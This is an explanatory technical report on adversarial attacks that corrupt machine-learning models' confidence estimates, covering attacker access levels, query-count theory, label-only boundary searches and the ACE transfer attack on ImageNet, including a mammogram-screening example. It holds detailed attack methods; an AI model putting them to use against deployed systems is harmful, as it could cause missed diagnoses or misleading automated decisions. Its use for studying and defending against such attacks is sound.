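# What query access lets an attacker do to a model's uncertainty estimates

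## Uncertainty estimates and what an attacker can see

Many machine-learning models attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction. This estimate, usually called the confidence, is a number or a set that indicates how likely the prediction is to be right. People and other software act on it. For example, a program can abstain, call an expert or raise an alarm when confidence is low, and let the prediction through unchecked when confidence is high. An attack on uncertainty estimates slightly alters an input to make the confidence wrong, often without changing the prediction.

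A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and gradients (derivatives that show how small changes to an input would change the output). A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients and works from the model's outputs, a substitute model the attacker owns, or both. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack that makes a classifier assign higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, followed with attacks that use the model's confidence scores. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends this research to language models and to models that answer questions about images.

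In breast-cancer screening, a model's uncertainty estimate can determine whether radiologists read a mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Dutch system in which a model gives every mammogram a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty. When the uncertainty is low, the model alone decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise two radiologists read the exam. The researchers used half of 41,469 past exams to set the thresholds and the other half to test the system. The model handled 38% of exams alone, and the cancer detection rate was nearly unchanged (6.6 per thousand, against 6.7 with radiologists only).

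One of those exams came from a 67-year-old woman with an invasive carcinoma. The model scored her at 40, too low for a recall, but with an uncertainty of 0.86, high enough to send the exam to the radiologists, who had in fact recalled her. Another woman's cancer scored 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which the system counted as certain, so no radiologist would have looked at her exam. If someone altered the first woman's image so that its uncertainty fell from 0.86 to 0.57, no radiologist would look at hers either, and her cancer would be missed. The model's verdict would still be "no recall", so a log of verdicts would show nothing odd. An attacker could also do damage by raising the uncertainty of the 38%, which would return every exam to double reading. No attacker took part in the study, and a real one would need some way to alter images before the model processes them.

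*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) names the two directions in which an attacker can push an uncertainty estimate. An overconfidence attack lowers the estimate and harms the system's integrity, because wrong answers pass as reliable. An underconfidence attack raises it and harms availability, because people stop using good answers or waste time checking them.

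### How a model produces an uncertainty estimate

Softmax confidence comes free with almost any neural classifier. The last layer computes one score, called a logit and written zₖ, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest pₖ is the predicted label, and that largest value is the confidence. Confidence roughly tracks the input's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, so an attacker can change the confidence a lot without changing the label. The formula doesn't guarantee that the confidence is a true probability. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The average confidence of an old 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy.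 A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by running the same input through a network N times with dropout left on. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so each pass has different units missing and the N softmax outputs can differ. The uncertainty estimate can be the variance of these outputs or the entropy of their average p̄, −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, which is zero when the average puts all its weight on one class and largest when it spreads the weight evenly.

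Instead of making random passes through one network, a deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several, often five, each trained from different random starting weights. If four members give "cat" 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.20, the ensemble's confidence is 0.80. An attacker then has to change the outputs of several networks with one perturbation. Running several networks for every prediction also raises the owner's computing costs.

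In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The score may be a softmax value or the output of a component trained for the purpose, such as the rejection output in SelectiveNet.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels. In the common version, the developer takes n labelled examples that the model did not train on and scores how badly the model did on each, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave the true label. The developer then picks an error rate α and uses the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as a cut-off. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most the cut-off, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. If new inputs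 come from the same source as the n examples, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, but this guarantee may not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Calibration, ranking and a worked example

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) separates two requirements for a confidence score. The score should be accurate as a probability, and it should rank likely mistakes below likely successes. An attack can ruin either property without ruining the other.

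Calibration concerns the values. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

so that out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins of equal width by confidence and, in each bin m with nₘ predictions, compares the accuracy with the average confidence:

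ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

For ranking, the usual measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call the foremost metric for selective classifiers. Sort the predictions from most to least confident and let rₖ be the error rate among the top k. Then

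AURC = (1/n) · Σₖ rₖ, for k from 1 to n

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate over all abstention thresholds, and lower is better. On CIFAR-100, Geifman and El-Yaniv's group measured an error rate of about 0.29 when a network answered everything and about 0.06 when it answered only the half of inputs it was most confident about. If a network makes any mistakes, its AURC is above zero even with a perfect confidence ranking, because full coverage includes those mistakes. This minimum depends only on accuracy, so when an attack doesn't change accuracy, any rise in AURC comes from worse ranking.

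The table follows ten made-up predictions, eight right and two wrong. The labels never change.

| Prediction | Right? | Confidence before | After an attack | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.805 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.803 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.801 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.799 |
| 5 | yes | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.797 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.795 |
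| 7 | yes | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.793 |
| 8 | yes | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.791 |
| 9 | no | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.809 |
| 10 | no | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.807 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **ECE** | | 0.025 | 0.545 | 0.000 |
| **AURC** | | 0.031 | 0.486 | 0.486 |

With four confidence bins of width 0.25, the top bin holds five predictions before the attack, all correct, with average confidence 0.97, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.03. The bin from 0.5 to 0.75 holds the other five, with accuracy 0.6 and average confidence 0.58, a gap of 0.02. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.025. The two mistakes have the lowest confidence, so rₖ is zero up to k = 8, then 1/9 and 2/10. The AURC is therefore 0.031, the lowest possible at this accuracy.

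The attacker now raises the confidence of the two wrong predictions and lowers that of the eight correct ones. The correct predictions have an average confidence of 0.565 (gap 0.435) and the wrong ones 0.985 (gap 0.985), so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.435 + 0.2 × 0.985 = 0.545. The error rates rₖ start at 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/4, and the AURC rises to 0.486. A system that answers only when confidence is above 0.9 now gives two wrong answers instead of the five correct ones it gave before.

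The last column applies a rescaling that squeezes the attacked confidences into a narrow band around 0.8 without changing their order. All ten predictions fall into one bin with accuracy 0.8 and average confidence 0.8, so the ECE drops to zero. The AURC stays at 0.486 because the two mistakes still have the highest confidences. The model is perfectly calibrated as measured by ECE, but its confidences don't help a user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any rescaling that preserves the order accepts the same inputs at every level of coverage, so it cannot change the selective risk.

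Temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, nearly fits this case. It divides all of an input's logits by one number T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a predicted label. But it can still change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has class probabilities 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another has 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. At T = 2 their confidences become 0.47 and 0.52, so the second input now ranks higher. The effect is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved the ECE of each of three CIFAR-100 networks and left the ranking largely unchanged. Histogram binning, which gives every prediction in a bin the same value, can make the ranking worse by creating ties.

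AURC can also stay the same when an attack succeeds. Subtracting 0.05 from every confidence in the "before" column preserves their order, so the AURC stays at 0.031, and the ECE only rises to 0.075. But a service with its threshold at 0.95 used to answer five of the ten inputs and now answers none, so an underconfidence attacker who wants to flood the human reviewers has completely succeeded.

### Levels of access

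The attacker with the least access has a substitute model and no contact with the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), which sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows, gives the example of a malware writer who cannot test a file against the victim's scanner. Such an attacker can try a transfer attack, computing a perturbation on the substitute and hoping it also works on the target. Its success depends on how similar the two models are, and therefore on how closely the attacker's training data resemble the target's.

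With label queries, the attacker can send inputs and see only the predicted label, as with a face-recognition service that reports just "match" or "no match". An attacker trying to cause a wrong label can tell from the reply whether the attack worked. If the goal is instead to change the confidence, the reply shows whether the label stayed the same but not whether the confidence moved, so the attacker needs another source, such as a substitute model, to work out how to change the input.

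An attacker learns a little more from an answer-or-abstain signal. Each reply is a label or a refusal, and a refusal means that the confidence fell below the threshold. The attacker therefore gets one bit about the confidence, which is the quantity under attack. Suya and colleagues' scheme does not include this level of access, but a selective classifier provides it whenever outsiders can see which cases it declines.

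Score queries return confidence values along with the label, either for every class or for the top few. Commercial services commonly return only the top few, but of the 164 attacks, Suya and colleagues found only one designed for that case. A top-few list may omit the class that an attacker who wants a wrong label is trying to promote. The list is much more useful to an attacker who targets confidence, because the top score alone is enough to guide an overconfidence attack, and the top two give the margin that an underconfidence attack has to shrink.

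Text-only access, which is what users of a chat model normally have, does not fit neatly into the order. The attacker can ask the model how sure it is and get a percentage back, as in a score query, but the model writes that percentage as text, and it may not match the probabilities inside the network. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests these stated confidences on models including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B.

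The strongest attacker has full access to the model. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) presents an attack for this setting that alters an image so that the model's internal confidence becomes misleading while its answer stays exactly the same. The attack needs the model's gradients, and a perturbation made for one model does not work on another, so its success is little evidence of what an attacker with only query access could do.

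Papers use "black-box" for most of these levels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term to attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, whose queries may return "labels or model confidences", so it covers both label and score queries. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker sees labels and has a substitute model, while Obadinma and colleagues' attacker sees scores. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025), the black-box attacker trains substitutes and then asks the target's owner to delete chosen training data, without altering any input. Two "black-box" results are comparable only if the attackers saw the same things. Suya and colleagues showed this for ordinary misclassification attacks. When they added substitute models to an older, seemingly weaker attack, a newer paper's claim to have beaten it no longer held.

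### Goals and constraints

Ledda and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding a perturbation δ, smaller than a limit ε, that minimizes the model's uncertainty U(x + δ) on an input x (overconfidence) or maximizes it (underconfidence). Some attackers push every input in the same direction, while others choose the direction for each input, as in the table, where confidence fell for right answers and rose for wrong ones.

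Their formulation places no constraint on the predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv, like Obadinma and colleagues, require the label to stay the same, so their attacks are label-preserving. Galil and El-Yaniv add this constraint for stealth. They imagine a loan company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident about and monitors the model's accuracy for signs of tampering. The company would detect an ordinary attack, which lowers accuracy, but not one that changes only the confidence. The constraint also limits the attack, because a perturbation that would move an input across the decision boundary has to be shrunk until it no longer does.

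Perturbation size is usually measured as the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, and a change of less than half a step disappears if software rounds the pixels back to 8 bits. Attacks on confidence can use smaller perturbations than attacks on the label because they don't have to reach the decision boundary and can succeed partially. Even moving one wrong answer above one correct answer in the confidence ranking does some damage.

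The query budget is the maximum number of inputs the attacker can send, per target input or in total. Rate limits, fees and the fear of detection reduce it, and it varies widely. Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries in one experiment, while an attacker who has the model on their own machine inside an encrypted enclave can query it without limit. Some defences try to make the attacker use up the budget before the attack succeeds. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes doing this by altering the returned scores slightly without changing the top label.

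Attackers may not have the true labels. Ruining the ranking as in the table requires knowing which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is a weakness of their method at scale, though another accurate model's predictions could be used in place of the true labels. Subtracting 0.05 from every confidence score doesn't require this knowledge. They also describe a cruder attack on the loan company that doesn't require it either, which raises the confidence of every "approve" and lowers that of every "reject", regardless of the applicant.

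## How many queries the theory says are needed

A white-box attacker computes the gradient of a model's confidence and moves the input along it. An attacker with score queries can estimate the same gradient by changing the input slightly and recording the change in confidence. Most published theory about such estimates concerns attacks that change the predicted label, so applying it to confidence requires some further derivation.

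### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let f(x) be the confidence that the model returns for an input x with d coordinates. In a colour image, each pixel has three coordinates, one per colour channel. To measure how f depends on coordinate i, the attacker sends two queries, one with that coordinate raised by a small step h and one with it lowered by h, and computes the central finite difference:

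ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

where eᵢ is 1 at coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. For a smooth f, the error is proportional to h². Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked image classifiers this way with h = 0.0001.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, so at two queries per coordinate, one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. An attack with 100 gradient steps would take about 30 million. A white-box attacker gets each gradient from a single forward and backward pass.

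Natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) applied to this problem in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changes all the coordinates at once. The attacker draws n random vectors uᵢ, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and computes

ĝ = (1/n) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x − h·uᵢ)] / (2h)

Each term in the estimate is a random direction scaled by the measured slope of f along it. The estimate takes 2n queries, and the attacker can choose any n. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses random directions for this reason to attack software that reads text from full-resolution document images, where measuring the slope one coordinate at a time would take too many queries.

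The price of a small n is a large error. If f is close to linear over the step, the expected squared error, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, is

(d + 1) / n

This formula follows from variance identities that Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. With 50 directions (100 queries) on the 224 by 224 image, it gives about 3,000, so the error is typically 55 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient's length would take 15 million directions, or 30 million queries, which is 100 times as many as measuring every coordinate separately. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions have no advantage for standard optimization methods that need accurate gradients. An attacker uses them because a rough estimate takes few queries.

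Worst-case theory also shows that a search without gradients can need many more queries. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) considers convex (bowl-shaped) functions and methods that compare two function values per step. To get within η of the minimum, gradient methods need on the order of 1/η² steps and two-value methods need d/η². No two-value method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) covers methods that make no random choices. To get within about 1/√d of the minimum, they need on the order of d² exact function values, up to logarithmic factors, but only d queries if each also returns a gradient. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified the lower bound. Both results apply to the hardest functions in a class and assume the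 goal is to get close to the minimum. A network's confidence is a different kind of function, and an attacker can stop as soon as it has moved far enough.

### Why practical attacks need far fewer

Ilyas and colleagues used NES to make a network assign a wrong label of their choice, changing no pixel by more than 0.05. The network's inputs had 268,203 coordinates, so one full finite-difference gradient estimate would have required 536,406 queries. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries, about 2% of that number.

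One reason is that a direction can help an attack even if most of its signs are random. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave an attack the correct sign of the gradient at a random 20% of coordinates and random signs everywhere else. One step of size 0.05 in that direction made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of ImageNet photographs.

The number of queries needed for a direction of that quality follows from the error formula. The cosine of the angle between the NES estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)). If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, a step that follows the signs of the estimate has this same fraction of the effect of a step that follows the true signs. With 20% of signs correct and the rest random, the fraction is 0.2 on average. Setting √(n/(n + d)) to 0.2 gives n = d/24, which for the 224 by 224 image is 6,272 directions,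 or 12,544 queries. A step with half that effect needs only about a quarter as many queries.

Attackers can also save queries by searching only a structured set of changes. The ZOO attack can optimize a 32 by 32 colour pattern and enlarge it to the size of the image. The pattern has 3,072 coordinates, so estimating a full gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per coordinate. A set this small may not contain a successful attack, in which case ZOO moves on to a finer pattern.

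*Prior Convictions* argues that random-direction estimates are close to optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. It then shows that attackers do have some advance knowledge, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and the gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is still mostly accurate. Using both facts reduced the average number of queries in a successful attack on an ImageNet classifier from 1,735 to 1,117, and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6%.

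Other attacks don't estimate the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) picks a direction from a fixed set, such as single pixels or smooth wave patterns, and tries adding and subtracting it to lower the predicted class's probability. Until the label changes, this is an underconfidence attack. Square Attack does a similar search with square patches. Suya and colleagues report that these searches tend to work better when the perturbation size is fixed, while gradient estimation tends to work better when the attacker wants the smallest possible perturbation. *GRAPE* (2026) keeps a statistical model of the gradient and sends the queries that should improve that model most. On small images, the next-best similar method needed 3.3 times as many queries.

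An attack on confidence can also use fewer queries by stopping short of the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class model is 95% confident and the system abstains below 90%. Confidence can be measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which for two classes equals the difference between the logits. The log-odds are 2.94 at 95%, 2.20 at 90% and zero at the boundary, so the attacker needs a shift of 0.75 to cause an abstention and 2.94 to change the label. While n is much smaller than d, the effect of an attack grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a quarter of the shift takes about a sixteenth of the queries. This estimate is derived here and assumes that the log-odds change linearly with the input.

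The log-odds are also more useful to an attacker than the confidence itself. The confidence p changes with the log-odds at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only 0.001 at 99.9%. An attacker can correct for this by converting each returned confidence to log-odds, provided that the service returns enough digits.

### When the confidence is random

With Monte Carlo dropout, two identical queries can return different confidences. Suppose that one pass through the network has variance s² and the service averages T passes for each query. Each reply then has variance s²/T. The finite difference subtracts two independent replies and divides by 2h, so its variance (derived here from elementary statistics) is

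(s²/T + s²/T) / (2h)² = s² / (2h²T)

Because h is squared, a step ten times smaller makes the variance 100 times larger. The attacker can repeat every query R times and average the results, which divides the variance by R but multiplies the number of queries by R. The T passes inside one query don't add to that number, so an owner who runs more passes to get a steadier uncertainty estimate also gives the attacker a steadier signal. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about defences that take a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. If the service reuses the same dropout masks for every query, the noise disappears.

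For NES, the same variance multiplies the number of directions needed for a given accuracy by

1 + s² / (2h²T‖g‖²)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. The table, also derived here, gives this multiplier for s = 0.05 and ‖g‖ = 1, which means that moving the image a distance of 0.01 along the gradient changes the confidence by 0.01.

| Step h | One pass per query | 50 passes per query |
|---|---|---|
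| 0.0001 | about 125,000 | about 2,500 |
| 0.001 | about 1,250 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 1.25 |

With ZOO's step of 0.0001 the attack would be hopeless, but with a step of 0.01 and 50 passes the noise adds only a quarter to the query budget. However, a large step gives a poor estimate of the slope at x, because f curves between the two points being compared. When Qin and colleagues raised the step from 0.01 to 0.05, the failure rate of NES on ImageNet rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

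Qin and colleagues also analysed the case where the owner adds random noise to every input. Their bound on the number of queries grows with (α + 0.71)², where α is the size of the owner's noise divided by the size of the attacker's step. Raising α from near zero to 1 makes the bound about six times larger. This is an upper bound, so an attacker may need fewer queries.

Randomness also makes success harder to confirm. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if it works in most runs on the same input, so the attacker needs extra queries to check.

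### What label queries reveal

Labels can show where the decision boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from any image that the model labels differently from the original and repeat three steps:

1. Bisect the line between the two images. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the uncertainty about where the boundary lies, so the precision that the algorithm uses takes about 26 queries for a 224 by 224 image.
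2. Query random points around the boundary point. Adding up the random directions that land on the far side and subtracting those that don't gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
3. Step in that direction, deeper into the wrong class, halving the step until the label is still wrong. The next bisection then ends closer to the original image.

On ImageNet, the median distance between the original and the altered image was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. A distance of 0.84 spread evenly over the image's 150,528 coordinates changes each one by about half of one 8-bit step. An earlier label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries, though for the harder task of producing a chosen label. It replaced the missing score with the share of randomly altered copies that received the chosen label, and each such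 estimate took many queries. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by bisecting less. It compares two directions by trying both at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that one is better.

At the boundary, a label is surprisingly informative. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive the cosine between the true perpendicular and an estimate from n labels. For a model without randomness, it is

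1 / √(1 + (d − 1) / (0.64·n))

For the 224 by 224 image, a cosine of 0.2 therefore takes about 9,850 label queries. NES needs 12,544 score queries for the same cosine, or about half that if it compares every score with the score from a single query at x instead of using pairs. The comparison between label and score queries is derived here, but it is consistent with an earlier theorem. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proved that for a class of convex functions, yes-or-no comparisons between two points reach the same rate of convergence as noisy function values.

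Away from a decision boundary, the model returns the same label for an input and all its close neighbours, whatever its confidence in each. The consequences, derived here, differ for attackers who want to lower confidence and those who want to raise it. At a boundary the top two classes have equal probability, so neither can exceed 50%. If there is a boundary within the allowed perturbation size, an underconfidence attacker can find it by bisection, stop just short of it, and know that the confidence is at most about 50% and the label is unchanged. An overconfidence attacker can probably raise the confidence by moving away from the boundary, but cannot confirm this from the returned labels.

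Randomness in the returned labels makes the boundary harder to find. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels a digit classifier returned, the perturbations that HopSkipJump found became almost four times larger, because one wrong label during bisection sends the search to the wrong place. Their attack, PopSkipJump, estimates the noise level as it searches and adjusts the number of queries accordingly. At 5% noise, it found perturbations as small as without noise and used about a third more queries than HopSkipJump. It also worked on networks with dropout, although at high noise levels it could need a million queries.

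The same randomness also reveals the model's uncertainty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that an attacker can estimate the probability of each label to any precision by repeating queries on one input. If a service runs a single dropout pass per query and returns only the label, the share of passes that agree is an uncertainty estimate. Measuring a share of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 256 queries (derived here from the usual sampling error). An attacker can then track how uncertainty changes even away from the decision boundary, as long as some passes still disagree.

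### Abstentions, rounded scores and prediction sets

A system that can abstain has a second boundary, between the inputs it answers and those it abstains on. *Playing it Safe* (2019) studies a classifier that abstains within a fixed distance of the decision boundary, and *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) also places the abstain region around that boundary, where confidence tends to be low. If a system abstains whenever its highest softmax probability is below a threshold τ, and τ is above 50%, it abstains everywhere on the decision boundary.

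The attacker can search the second boundary with the same tools (this application is derived here). Every point on it has a confidence of exactly τ, so the direction perpendicular to it is the gradient of the confidence, which labels alone don't reveal. An underconfidence attacker starts from an answered input and looks for the nearest refused one. An overconfidence attacker starts from a refused input, such as the first woman's mammogram, and looks for the nearest one that the system answers with the wanted label. By the formula for labels, a gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.2 again takes about 9,850 queries. The signal still doesn't show how far an input's confidence is above or below τ, but an attacker who only needs to change whether the system answers doesn't need that information.

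About half of those 9,850 queries would be refused, so a system that passes refusals to an expert would send that person almost 5,000 nearly identical images. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that a simple query count understates the difficulty of an attack when some queries trigger further checks or an account suspension. They redesigned label-only attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, in some cases by sending many more queries in total.

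Rounding hides small changes in a score. For the earlier gradient of length 1, a typical coordinate has a slope of about 0.0026, so the two scores in a central difference with h = 0.0001 differ by about 0.0000005. A service that returns five decimals would usually show no change. Along a random direction with h = 0.01, the two scores typically differ by 0.02, which is visible even with two decimals.

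Berahas and colleagues' bound on the error of a full finite-difference gradient makes the trade-off more general. If rounding moves a score by at most r, the error is at most

√d · (M·h²/6 + r/h)

where M measures how quickly the curvature of f can change. The first term grows with the step and the second shrinks, and the best step is the cube root of 3r/M. It follows that each decimal the service drops makes the best step 2.2 times larger and the bound 4.6 times larger. The attacker loses accuracy gradually, with no point at which rounding shuts the attack out.

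Rounding hinders an attacker most when the model is very confident. With two decimals, everything above 99.5% appears as 1.00. In a two-class model, an attacker who starts at 99.99% must move more than 40% of the way to the decision boundary, in log-odds, before the rounded score changes. Below 99.5%, the attacker can use bisection to find each point where the last digit changes, so a score with two decimals works like an abstention signal with about a hundred thresholds. These results are this report's own derivations. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested rounding against a different threat, attackers who use queries to copy a model. The most resilient of its attacks on decision trees was unaffected until the service rounded scores to two decimals.

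The size of a conformal prediction set is a coarser signal. Suppose the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, the set contains only the first label, and its size stays at one until the second label reaches 0.30. If the service returns the set itself, the attacker can search for the boundary where each label enters or leaves. If it returns only the size, the attacker can't detect one label replacing another.

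The closest published method for such a signal is again the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues. In its general form, the attack averages the target label's rank in a list, also a whole number, over random changes to the input. The average varies smoothly even though each rank does not, so the attacker can estimate its gradient. The same averaging could be applied to set sizes, although that step is derived here and does not come from the paper. For example, 100 altered copies might return 70 sets of one label and 30 sets of two, for an average of 1.3 with a standard error of about 0.05. The attacker would need 100 queries to get one imprecise value, whereas a single score query returns an exact one.

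## Experiments with substitute models and label queries

By the estimate above, an attacker who sees only labels needs about 9,850 queries to get a useful gradient for one photograph. An attacker who owns a similar model can compute a gradient on that model instead, and query the target only to check that its label hasn't changed. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this combination in 2021 and named it the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE).

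### The ACE algorithm

For an image x whose true label the attacker knows, ACE has four steps:

1. The attacker asks the target for its label on x.
2. On the substitute, the attacker computes the gradient of the softmax confidence in that label and keeps only the signs. The result, η, has an entry of +1 or −1 for each coordinate of the image.
3. If the target's label is right, the attacker forms x − ε·η to lower the confidence. If it is wrong, the attacker forms x + ε·η to raise it.
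4. The attacker sends the altered image to the target. If the label is the same as before, the attack on this image is complete. Otherwise the attacker halves ε and returns to step 3. After 15 failed checks, the attacker gives up and leaves the image unaltered.

Each image takes one query for the original label and between 1 and 15 checks, so at most 16 label queries. Most images need far fewer. On the EfficientNetB0 network, with a starting ε of 0.005, the average ε after halving was 0.00446. An image that failed its first check ended at 0.0025 or less, so between 78% and 89% of the images (derived here) must have passed that check and needed only two queries each.

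The attacker uses label queries to choose the size of the step but takes its direction entirely from the substitute model, so the attack's success depends on how closely the substitute's gradient matches the target's.

### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The substitute was an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, none of which was the target. In one of the paper's illustrations, the attack causes EfficientNet to assign higher confidence to the label "tank" for a pair of binoculars than for a real tank.

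The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000. The "random order" column, added here, shows the expected value for a confidence score that carries no information. Such a score ranks predictions at random, so the expected error rate among the top k predictions equals the overall error rate for every k. The expected AURC therefore equals the overall error rate too.

| Target | Accuracy | Before | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random order |
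|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 282 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 81.0 | 209.8 | 359.7 | 229 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 265 |

Accuracy stayed the same in every run, as the algorithm guarantees. At ε = 0.005, the AURC of ResNet50 rose from 69.9 to 436.9. This is far above the 240 expected from ranking answers at random, so a user who relied on the model's most confident answers would have done better choosing answers at random. The highest possible AURC at that accuracy, with every mistake ranked above every correct answer, is about 582.

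At ε = 0.005, the other four networks' confidence scores became much worse at ranking predictions but stayed better than random. EfficientNetB0, for example, went from 69.1 to 185.1, still below the random level of 223. All five networks became worse than random only at ε = 0.05. The paper's abstract describes networks that end up more confident in their mistakes than in their correct answers. In the black-box tests, this required either a substitute with the target's own architecture or the largest perturbation.

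The perturbation in the ε = 0.0005 column is about an eighth of one step in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase it from an ordinary image file. It is a threat only if the attacker can pass unrounded numbers to the model. An ε of 0.005 is slightly more than one step.

### How closely the substitute must match

ResNet50 was the only target with the same architecture as the substitute, which probably explains why the attack harmed it most. But the five targets also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't establish this. Galil and El-Yaniv ran a better test by keeping the target fixed and changing the substitute. The target was an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks, whose AURC (again times 1,000) was 63.8 before the attack. At ε = 0.005, a substitute made of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG networks raised it to 182.1, and a substitute made of other ResNet50 networks raised it to 279.1.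 A random ranking would score 224 for this target, so only the matching substitute made the ranking worse than random.

The ensemble was also more robust than a single ResNet50, which had reached 436.9 when the attack used matching networks. A single perturbation has to lower or raise the average of five networks, and a direction that works on one may affect the others less.

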